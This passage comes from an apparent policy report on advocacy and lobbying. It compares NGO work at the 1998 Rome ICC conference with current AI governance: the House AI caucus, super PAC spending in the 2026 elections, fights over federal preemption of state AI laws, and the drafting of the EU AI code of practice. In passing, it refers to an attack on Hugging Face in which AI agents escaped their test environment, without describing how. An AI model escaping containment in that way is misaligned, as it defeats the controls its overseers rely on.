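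The defeat means the court cannot try a ruler who massacres citizens at home, in a country that has not joined, unless that country consents or the Security Council refers the case. Human Rights Watch called the rule a "passport for travelling tyrants", because arresting such a ruler abroad does not give the court jurisdiction. The NGOs did win a rule that countries automatically accept the court's authority over all three main crimes when they join. France obtained an exception that lets a country opt out for war crimes once, for seven years. Only France and Colombia had used it when Glasius was writing.

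### Gender and forced pregnancy

A few women's rights activists at the preparatory talks in February 1997 saw that the draft would neglect crimes against women unless they organised. They founded the Women's Caucus for Gender Justice, which had more than 300 member organisations by the time of the Rome conference. Its members built on their work with the Yugoslavia tribunal, which had let rape victims testify anonymously and appointed an officer for gender issues in the prosecutor's office. UN conferences in Vienna and Beijing had already adopted non-binding declarations on women's rights, and the caucus wanted to put similar commitments into criminal law.

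The caucus faced organised opposition from other NGOs. Anti-abortion groups, backed by the Vatican and Arab governments, came to Rome to remove any wording that someone might later use to support abortion. They objected to the word "gender" throughout the statute and to a new crime of forced pregnancy. The caucus wanted that crime included because captors in the Bosnian war had raped women and held them until they gave birth. The opponents feared that a court might apply the crime to a government that refused a woman an abortion. Many of them also opposed the court itself as a threat to national sovereignty.

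The statute includes forced pregnancy but defines it narrowly, as unlawfully confining a woman who has been forcibly made pregnant, with the intent to change the ethnic make-up of a population or to commit other grave violations of international law. It adds that the definition does not affect national laws on pregnancy. This compromise kept the crime that the caucus wanted and directly addressed the main objection, much as Argentina's panel of judges had done for the prosecutor. In 2021 the court issued its first conviction for forced pregnancy, against a commander of the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group.

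Governments settled the dispute over "gender" in a similar way, keeping the word but defining it as referring to "the two sexes, male and female, within the context of society". The mention of two sexes reassured the caucus's opponents, and "within the context of society" gave the caucus some room to argue that the term covers social roles as well as biology.

Besides this crime, the caucus got the statute to name rape, sexual slavery, enforced prostitution and enforced sterilisation as crimes, and to require the prosecutor to appoint advisers on sexual violence. Glasius writes that women's groups wanted many clauses on gender and got them. But the anti-abortion groups also influenced the text, using the same method of combining a group devoted to one issue with governments willing to speak for it. The narrow definitions address their objections.

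### Weapons

The peace groups were much less successful. Some wanted the statute to make the use or threat of nuclear weapons a war crime, and they also sought bans on other indiscriminate weapons. The adopted statute covers poison, poison gas and expanding bullets, but omits nuclear weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Using other weapons could count as a war crime only if governments first banned them comprehensively and then amended the statute to list them in an annex.

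All five permanent members of the Security Council had nuclear weapons and acted together on this issue. The main support for a nuclear ban came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, with India leading on this point. The movement split in Rome, when many African governments joined the supporters of a strong court. India also had nuclear weapons and was one of the court's main opponents, so it was a poor ally for groups that wanted the conference to succeed.

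The peace groups were also few and divided. They made up 8% of the NGOs accredited to the conference, compared with 31% for human rights groups and 14% for women's groups. Some came out of the anti-nuclear movement of the 1980s, and those in Rome were mostly American. Others worked on ending civil wars and wanted much the same things as the human rights groups. The human rights groups held nearly all the seats on the coalition's steering committee.

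In December 1997, after pressure from the coalition, the Like-Minded Group agreed on four basic positions, which included an independent prosecutor, automatic jurisdiction over the main crimes and attention to victims, particularly women and children. The list didn't mention weapons or trying suspects without any government's consent. Across the four outcomes, issues on the list mostly succeeded and the others mostly failed. The governments may simply have listed what they already expected to win, and four outcomes are too few to rule that out. Still, the Rome negotiations suggest that advocates do better if they get a demand into their allies' shared platform before the final bargaining starts, because they will probably not be in the room when it ends.

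### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November 2026. Its 29 initial members, eight of them Republicans, include the three co-chairs. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers the Republican share notable because the White House has firmly opposed regulating AI.

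Many of the caucus's members were already working on AI safety. In September Beyer led a letter from ten representatives asking House leaders to take up AI safety bills immediately, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports. Six of the ten later became founding members.

Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) sets out plans for the caucus to write its own proposals and endorse existing bipartisan bills. After a serious AI incident, the caucus will bring in developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and suggest responses. It will also connect congressional offices with outside experts, campaign publicly and give members who don't sit on the relevant committees a way to contribute. Lau and colleagues add that members would use their contacts in industry,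 government and the intelligence agencies to work out what caused an incident.

A caucus can't issue subpoenas as a committee can, so after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the developer could decide whether to brief members, what to tell them and when. A quick briefing could still help if members learned which clause in a pending bill would have applied.

Outside groups can brief the caucus and suggest wording, but House rules don't allow a caucus to accept money or services from them. It is unclear which advocacy groups or companies, if any, pressed for its creation or support it now. This makes its independence harder to judge, since both safety groups and AI developers will want to supply its experts.

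By early December the caucus had announced plans but no bill or endorsement of its own. The closest thing to a bill was an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which three members, Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published under their own names on the day the caucus launched. Their work on it must have begun before the caucus existed. According to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could still pass stricter laws. Beyer said the three were seeking advice on the legal text, so advocates can still offer wording.

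The members disagree about what to do. Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a bill in July that would require developers to be able to shut their models down. Greg Casar, another founding member, announced plans with Senator Bernie Sanders for a permanent ban on superintelligence, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. A member could support the shutdown bill and oppose the ban.

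Preemption also divides the caucus's members. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, whose June discussion draft would have overridden state laws, both joined, as did Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters, two Democrats who supported the draft. But Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's later version, which has floor preemption, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

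### From membership to legislation

The committees still control the text. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September eleven bills split off from the June draft had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor. The drafters had divided it partly because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where the caucus can't schedule a hearing or vote on amendments as a body, though any of its members who sit on the committee can.

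This weakness may also have made the caucus easier to create, because a caucus takes no authority away from committee leaders. Some Democrats have proposed a special House panel on AI for the new Congress, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their authority.

Research on Congress suggests that caucuses matter mostly because of the contacts and information they provide. Susan Webb Hammond's 1998 book describes them as a way for members to put issues on the agenda and coordinate outside party and committee structures. In a 2013 book comparing caucuses in Congress and the European Parliament, the political scientists Nils Ringe and Jennifer Victor argue that caucuses connect legislators who would otherwise seldom work together, and that information, including expertise from outside groups, travels through those connections. If so, the AI caucus's briefings may matter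 more than its endorsements, because they could reach members who have never worked on AI.

Any effect on laws is much harder to measure. Legislators join caucuses on subjects they already care about, so they would probably introduce more bills on those subjects anyway. Process tracing could give better evidence. For example, it might show that the caucus recommended a clearer definition of a reportable incident, and that a committee with no earlier plans to change the definition then adopted it.

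The caucus began with only eight Republicans, but its Republican members could be important if Democrats try to override a presidential veto. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats from January, enough to pass a bill there without Republican help. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes, or 290 if every member votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans.

### What AI talks have in common with Rome

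International talks on AI have some elements of the Rome coalition, including civil society networks with specific demands and a red lines campaign whose secretariat is in touch with diplomats. Legislators have also tried to influence the talks. In September, members of the House's bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) wrote to President Trump during his meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, to ask that the two countries coordinate on safety testing and incident reporting.

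Most of all, the red lines campaign lacks a draft treaty on the limits it wants. The Rome teams could divide up the work because governments were negotiating a statute article by article, and each team could report on how its articles were changing. A general discussion of AI governance gives advocates very little text to amend. The campaign also lacks a committed group of states, so it has no counterpart to the Like-Minded officials who told the shadow teams about closed meetings.

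Advocates could count votes as the coalition did, without waiting for a treaty, by recording which governments support each proposed red line. But the counts mattered in Rome partly because the conference could decide by vote. On the last evening, the United States and India proposed amendments, and the other governments voted to take no action on them. The conference then adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. In a consensus forum, such as the talks on autonomous weapons, 83% support would not be enough to adopt an agreement, but a count could show supporters whether they had enough countries to start separate negotiations.

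Companies would also play a much larger part than they did in Rome, where few businesses had money at stake. Two of the coalition's most useful services were following every working group and lending experts to small delegations. AI developers can afford to do both, but governments that relied on them for this help would risk regulatory capture.

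## Direct lobbying and election spending in Washington

Legislators who join an AI caucus have usually already decided that the subject matters. Political scientists disagree about whether lobbyists gain more from meeting such legislators or undecided ones.

### Persuading the undecided or helping friends

In the older account, lobbying is persuasion. A lobbyist knows something a legislator doesn't, such as what an audit would cost a company or how voters in the district would react to a bill. The legislator knows the lobbyist has an interest in the answer, so the information is more credible if the legislator can check it or if a lobbyist caught lying would lose access. If this account is right, lobbyists would mostly visit members who are undecided or mildly opposed, because firm allies would vote their way anyway.

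Studies of Congress have often found that lobbyists spend much of their time with allies. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006), offers an explanation. Legislators support more causes than their offices have time to work on. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft wording and news of how other members will vote is in effect adding staff to the office. This help is useful only to a legislator who already wants the bill, so lobbyists give it to their allies.

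Suppose a legislator's office can spend 100 hours a month on two bills it supports, and plans to give 40 to an AI bill and 60 to a housing bill. A safety group then does 20 hours of drafting for the AI bill. If the office keeps to its plan, the AI bill gets 60 hours. If it moves ten of its own hours to housing, the AI bill still gets 50. Either way, the AI bill is more likely to advance, even though the legislator's opinion of it hasn't changed.

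If lobbying works by persuasion, lobbyists should mostly visit undecided members, and some of those members should change position. If it works as a subsidy, lobbyists should mostly visit allies, especially those on the relevant committee, who should then produce more bills, amendments and hearings without changing their views. But visits to allies can also be a form of persuasion. David Austen-Smith and John Wright argued in *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994) that groups also lobby their allies to stop opponents from winning them over.

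American disclosure rules make this hard to test for lobbying on AI. Lobbyists must report every quarter how much they spent or earned, which bills they worked on and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to report which members of Congress they met or what they asked for.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early interview study, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts who follow AI policy closely how AI companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning efforts to shape which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes direct lobbying. Ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, and nine their control of information that officials need. Seven mentioned officials' deference to prestigious companies, and seven mentioned companies' influence over the media. The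 experts mostly feared that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others.

These counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works. A public campaign is easy to notice even if it fails, but a successful private meeting may leave no trace. The study also predates the first big AI super PAC (a kind of election fund), which launched in August 2025.

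### The fight over state AI laws

Companies want Congress to override state AI laws partly because there are so many. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA, the trade association behind the $600 billion estimate, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Opponents of an override reply that Congress has passed very little to replace the state laws.

| Date | Text | Effect on state laws |
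|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Clause in a budget bill | Ten-year moratorium; removed by the Senate |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Federal lawsuits, and loss of some broadband money |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Asks Congress for one national standard |
| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bars new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
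| November 2026 | Trahan's summary of a revised bill | Overrides weaker laws, keeps stricter ones |

The budget clause offered no federal safety rules in return for the moratorium. Technology companies supported the clause, while state attorneys general from both parties and a group of Republican governors objected. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, then voted to remove it. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

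President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Because a president can't repeal state laws, the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's supporters opposed it. The head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws.

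Lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department may have contributed to Colorado's decision to replace its 2024 AI Act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a new law centred on telling people when AI is in use. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reports. But Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025 after businesses objected, so they might have weakened it anyway.

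In its framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, praised the framework's urgency and warned that overly strict rules might end up in court. EPIC called the framework light on protection. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC network Leading the Future, urged Congress to adopt it. CCIA was also opposing individual state bills. It opposed Connecticut's broad AI bill at a hearing in March and asked for a veto in May, but the governor signed it.

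Obernolte and Trahan's June draft offered the two sides a trade. Companies would get three years of relief from state laws on how developers build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use AI. In return, the largest developers would face federal duties, including audits, and penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that a California law on publishing summaries of training data would also be preempted.

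Most of the groups that responded publicly rejected this trade. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed any override of states' authority over AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety group, called the override a "generational mistake". Roll Call reports that ARI had begun advertising in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, days before the draft came out. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but didn't think this justified overriding the states.

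The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, narrowed the override to three subjects: risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserved general laws, rules for businesses and people that use AI, protections for minors and states' control over their own purchasing. The training-data law doesn't obviously fall under any of the three subjects. These changes addressed many of the objections from unions and consumer groups, but did much less for the safety groups, because the three remaining subjects are the core of the frontier safety laws. Nine organisations, not including CCIA, praised the bill in a statement from Trahan's office. The published texts don't show whose comments led to the changes.

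Trahan's November summary went further and adopted floor preemption. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the revised bill would also widen the duty to report incidents. Developers would face new disclosure and audit duties covering *recursive self-improvement*, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people.

The bill is now unlikely to pass in its first Congress. At a broadband industry conference in September, Obernolte said that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that the whole package might be ready for a floor vote in December, Saxena reports. As of 1 December, Trahan was still reworking the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and lawmakers would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats,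 but opponents can block most bills unless 60 senators vote to proceed. Trahan's version would therefore need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it, and Trump could still veto it.

If Congress passes nothing, the state laws stay in force, so companies that want to override them need a new federal law, while their opponents only have to block one. But safety groups need the votes to pass new federal duties, such as a national audit requirement.

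### How super PACs work

A *super PAC* is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as it stays independent of the candidates it supports. Truthout's *Outside Groups Have Spent Nearly $2 Billion on Campaigns This Election Cycle* traces super PACs to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* and a related lawsuit. A super PAC must name its donors in filings to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but a nonprofit working alongside it can pay for issue advertisements without naming its own.

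Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to back candidates who favour light regulation and one national rulebook for AI. Its affiliated super PACs are Think Big, for Democrats, and American Mission, for Republicans. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

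Public First, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards, followed a few months later with the same structure. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). This condition has limited effect because money for issue campaigns can free other donors' money for elections.

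The same people sometimes direct both lobbying and election spending. Brad Carson co-founded Public First and is the president of ARI, which ran the advertisements aimed at Trahan.

### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for the two networks differ by a factor of two or more because they count different things.

| Network | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million | Raised by the whole network, by its own account in April 2026 |
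| Leading the Future | $75.8 million | Raised by its three main super PACs, from filings available in July |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Total spending, as reported after the election |
| Leading the Future | About $37 million | Spending for or against candidates for Congress |
| Public First | $80 million | Raised by its nonprofit |
| Public First | $63 million | Total spending, by its own account |
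| Public First | About $24 million | Spending for or against candidates for Congress, to 26 October |

Leading the Future's main committee raised $50.1 million in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The committee's report to the FEC, Leading the Future (2026), lists another $25.2 million for the first quarter of 2026. The sum, $75.3 million, is almost exactly the total in Molly White's tracker, Citation Needed, for the main committee and its two affiliated super PACs combined. The affiliates therefore raised very little on their own. The main committee funds them, and it transferred $10 million to each in the second quarter, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports. Adding the three committees' receipts without removing these transfers would count the same money twice.

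That leaves about $64 million of the $140 million that the network announced, a total reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of it was probably promised money that hadn't arrived, such as a second $25 million from the Brockmans. Some may have gone to the nonprofit, which doesn't have to publish its donors. The filings don't show how much was in each group.

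The $37 million combines Leading the Future's spending on primaries and on the general election. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report, puts the primary spending at $27.4 million, and the general election added about $10 million. The total is fairly close to a separate count in UA.News' *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections* (2026), which gives about $36 million by late October for all groups that favour looser rules. The $54 million total comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and probably also includes overheads and state races, such as the race for governor of Florida, on which the network spent more than $2 million.

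It's hard to see who ultimately received the money. The two affiliates paid $38.7 million to a pair of Delaware companies for services ranging from consulting to advertising, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on election money, complained to the FEC that this hides the real suppliers. Leading the Future says its methods are legal, and the FEC currently has too few members to rule on the complaint.

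Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves about $23 million for Public First, which had spent another $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October. These figures leave out nearly $40 million of the $63 million that Public First reports. Part of that went to other committees, including $3 million to one backing Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and part was probably spent on issue advertising or in the last week of the campaign.

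Stan cites a wider total of $79 million, which covers spending by every AI super PAC across 68 House and Senate seats. That is about 2.5% of the $3.1 billion that all independent groups had spent on congressional races by 24 October.

### The Bores primary and the general election

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's total for both sides is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

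Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024. Fairshake visibly punished a few opponents so that others would hesitate to regulate the industry, and it gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. The Bores result is poor evidence that this works for AI. The side with nearly twice as much money lost, so money can't have been the only factor. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) points out that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The defeat did not frighten other legislators into dropping the subject either, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later.

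In the general election the network mostly avoided close races. A week before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The main exception was South Carolina, where two of Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Just over half of that came from a new committee that promotes data centres, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

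Leading the Future had backed 48 candidates, and 41 of them (85%) had won when NDTV Profit reported, with two races undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59%) won. These rates are weak evidence of either network's influence because Leading the Future chose so many candidates who were going to win anyway.

Giving money to a safe candidate makes more sense as a way to help an ally or gain access. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that Leading the Future supported Obernolte in a June primary and described its investment as standing behind "proven legislative champions". On the other side, Public First similarly backed Celeste Maloy, who wrote the SAFE AI Act outline with two others. Hall and Deardorff wrote about labour and information rather than money, but the choice of recipients follows the same logic.

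That explanation doesn't fit other recipients well. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-chair of the House AI caucus who wants developers to be able to shut their models down. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, whom it backed for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. The network may have been buying goodwill from likely winners, or it may have chosen badly.

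### Brockman's withdrawn donation

Pressure from within a company also affected the campaign money. Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told the *New York Times* that the second half would arrive by the end of March. In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The public learned of this only on 30 September.

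OpenAI employees had criticised the first donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a blog post on the company's political activity. In the published post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after publication, Brockman apologised in his message for how much of a distraction the super PAC had become for people at the company.

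The message is good evidence that the staff's reaction mattered, because Brockman wrote it at the time and didn't intend it for publication. It doesn't show that the reaction was decisive, because the money was already more than two months late and Brockman had said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The message seems to date from around 11 June, before New York voted on 23 June, although NDTV Profit places the staff backlash after the Bores race. The advertisements against Bores may have angered the staff, but his defeat came too late to explain the decision.

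According to Stan, some OpenAI employees went further in July and promised to jointly donate over $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. Guardrails Alliance later said that pressure from inside and outside the company had changed Brockman's mind, though the group had an obvious interest in saying so.

Losing the donation didn't stop Leading the Future from spending, since it finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank. The loss may have mattered more as a signal to other donors. The network reported no new donations between July and September, and in October its only named Democratic funder, Ron Conway, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. The loss did not affect Brockman's separate $25 million gift to Trump's super PAC in 2025, which The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA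 Inc* reports.

### Money, voters and incidents

Commentators disagree about what drove the changes in the federal text. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. Hashim and Irwin argue that AI incidents and voters' demand for regulation overwhelmed the influence of that spending. The order of events rules out some versions of each claim.

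Leading the Future launched about eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, so its money did not affect that vote, and neither did Public First's. Since then, each version of the House bill has moved further from what Leading the Future wanted, though its spending might have slowed the change.

AI incidents can't explain the June draft, which already included audits and incident reports before the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act appeared in the same month as the attack, which left little time for a rewrite. The attack could have influenced the November version, whose wider incident reporting and new duties on self-improving AI are plausible responses to agents that escaped their test environment. Floor preemption is a less natural response, because someone alarmed by the attack could equally argue for one strict national law or for stricter laws in several states.

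Public opinion has a similar weakness as an explanation. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it helped. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending, according to the NDTV Profit article. But HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports polls in which few voters ranked AI among the issues deciding their vote. Voters who want AI regulated also may not care whether Congress or a state does it.

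The change of House majority better explains the switch to floor preemption. While Republicans controlled the House, Trahan needed a Republican partner, and she probably had to agree to override state laws to get one to accept audits. Democrats won the House on 3 November, and sixteen days later Trahan published the summary of the new version without Obernolte's agreement. Unions, safety groups and fellow Democrats had been attacking the override since June, so they may have given her a reason to drop it that she could act on only after the election. If so, voters' worries about AI mattered only as far as they helped Democrats win.

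Dated drafts from Trahan's office would be the best way to check this. If floor preemption was in a draft from before 3 November, the election result can't have prompted it, and if it was in one from before the July attack, the attack can't have prompted it either. Letters and meeting notes could show whether ARI or the unions supplied the wording.

To isolate the effect of money, a researcher would compare members whom a network backed or attacked with similar members whom it ignored. If the money worked, their positions on preemption should have diverged after the spending and not before. The comparison should exclude people like Obernolte, who agreed with Leading the Future before it spent anything. If public opinion influenced members, those from the districts most worried about AI should have changed position first. If incidents influenced them, members in both safe and marginal seats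 should have begun supporting stricter clauses soon after July.

A vote on floor preemption in the new Congress would provide some of this evidence. McAdams and Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future, would have to choose between their party's bill and the position of a network that helped elect them.

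## The European code of practice and technical standards

Lobbying on the EU's rules for advanced AI is better documented than lobbying in Congress, because the drafters released successive versions and Germany's lobbying register publishes papers that companies send to officials.

### Why the AI Act left its detail to later texts

The AI Act follows a method the EU has used for product safety since 1985. Legislators set essential requirements, and private standards organisations write *harmonised standards* that spell out how to meet them. Authorities presume that a company following such a standard complies with the law. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, shows how much the Act leaves undefined. For example, the Act requires the remaining risk from a "high-risk" AI system, such as one used in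 schools or courts, to be "acceptable", but doesn't say how much risk is acceptable.

Legislators added rules for *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT, late in the process. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that legislators chose a code of practice because the standards organisations could not have produced detailed rules for these models within the Act's short timetable.

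The companies that develop the models wanted the duties to fall only on businesses that use the models in products. In December 2023, however, negotiators for the European Parliament, the member states and the European Commission met for 36 hours and kept some duties for developers. The strictest apply to models that pose *systemic risk*, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Developers of these models must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, but the negotiators left most of the detail to the code.

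Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, blames lobbying by technology companies for severely weakening the binding duties. The short timetable explains why negotiators chose a code over a standard, but not why they put so little detail in the Act itself. Lake's thesis on the Act can't settle whether lobbying was the cause, because it measured topics rather than positions.

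Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that its own methods satisfy the Act. Signatories get a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, according to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

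### Writing the code

In September 2024 the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The chairs' opening statement in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the number of written responses at each stage.

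| Date | Stage | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Opening consultation closes | 427 |
| November 2024 | First draft | 354 |
| December 2024 | Second draft | 336 |
| March 2025 | Third draft | Due within 19 days |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | |

The Act had set a deadline of 2 May, so the code was about ten weeks late.

Most participants had little chance to speak. Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees said that participants submitted questions in advance through an online platform, where others could vote for them, and that the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During meetings, participants could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or type comments.

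Model developers took part in the same process but also had separate workshops with the chairs. The AI Office invited just over 30 companies, 15 of them American. Interviewees said that officials had promised to share the minutes with other participants but did not. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

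The AI Office also did not give participants a full list of who was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down names as they appeared on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. At the Rome conference on the International Criminal Court, advocates had formed caucuses and divided up the text among themselves, which is much harder to do when they don't know who else is in the meeting.

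### What changed between drafts

Two short papers show what large developers wanted changed in the second draft. Google's German subsidiary sent the company's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* to Germany's finance ministry on 17 February 2025, according to an entry in the German lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung*, 2025). Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* went to the economics ministry a week earlier, according to the register. The third draft appeared on 11 March.

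| Provision | Earlier draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Second draft: every signatory must assess the risk | Not on the mandatory list |
| Outside checks before release | Third draft: external risk assessments, including tests of the model | External tests of the model |
| Performance indicators | Second draft: included | None |
| Review of the safety framework | Second draft: report every six months | Assess every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt |
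| Retaliation against whistleblowers | Third draft: a commitment not to retaliate | Not retaliating is an example of good practice |

Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that assessing the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination become optional, and the code's third draft made it optional. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes from the shared wording that the companies coordinated, though both could have copied a trade association's text.

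The draft changed to match the earlier request, which is good evidence of influence. But the chairs also had a legal reason to make the change. The Act defines systemic risks as those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. Gardhouse and colleagues mention early language models that associated Muslims with violence and hiring tools that disadvantaged applicants by race and gender.

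Civil society groups and eight current and former members of the European Parliament objected to how the third draft treated risks to fundamental rights. The final code keeps discrimination off the mandatory list but says that signatories "will draw upon" examples that include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material when they look for further systemic risks. This is firmer than the third draft, which listed such risks for "potential consideration". Developers still decide whether a risk from their own model counts as systemic.

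The four risks that remain mandatory are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list is closer to the priorities of groups focused on catastrophe than to those of rights groups.

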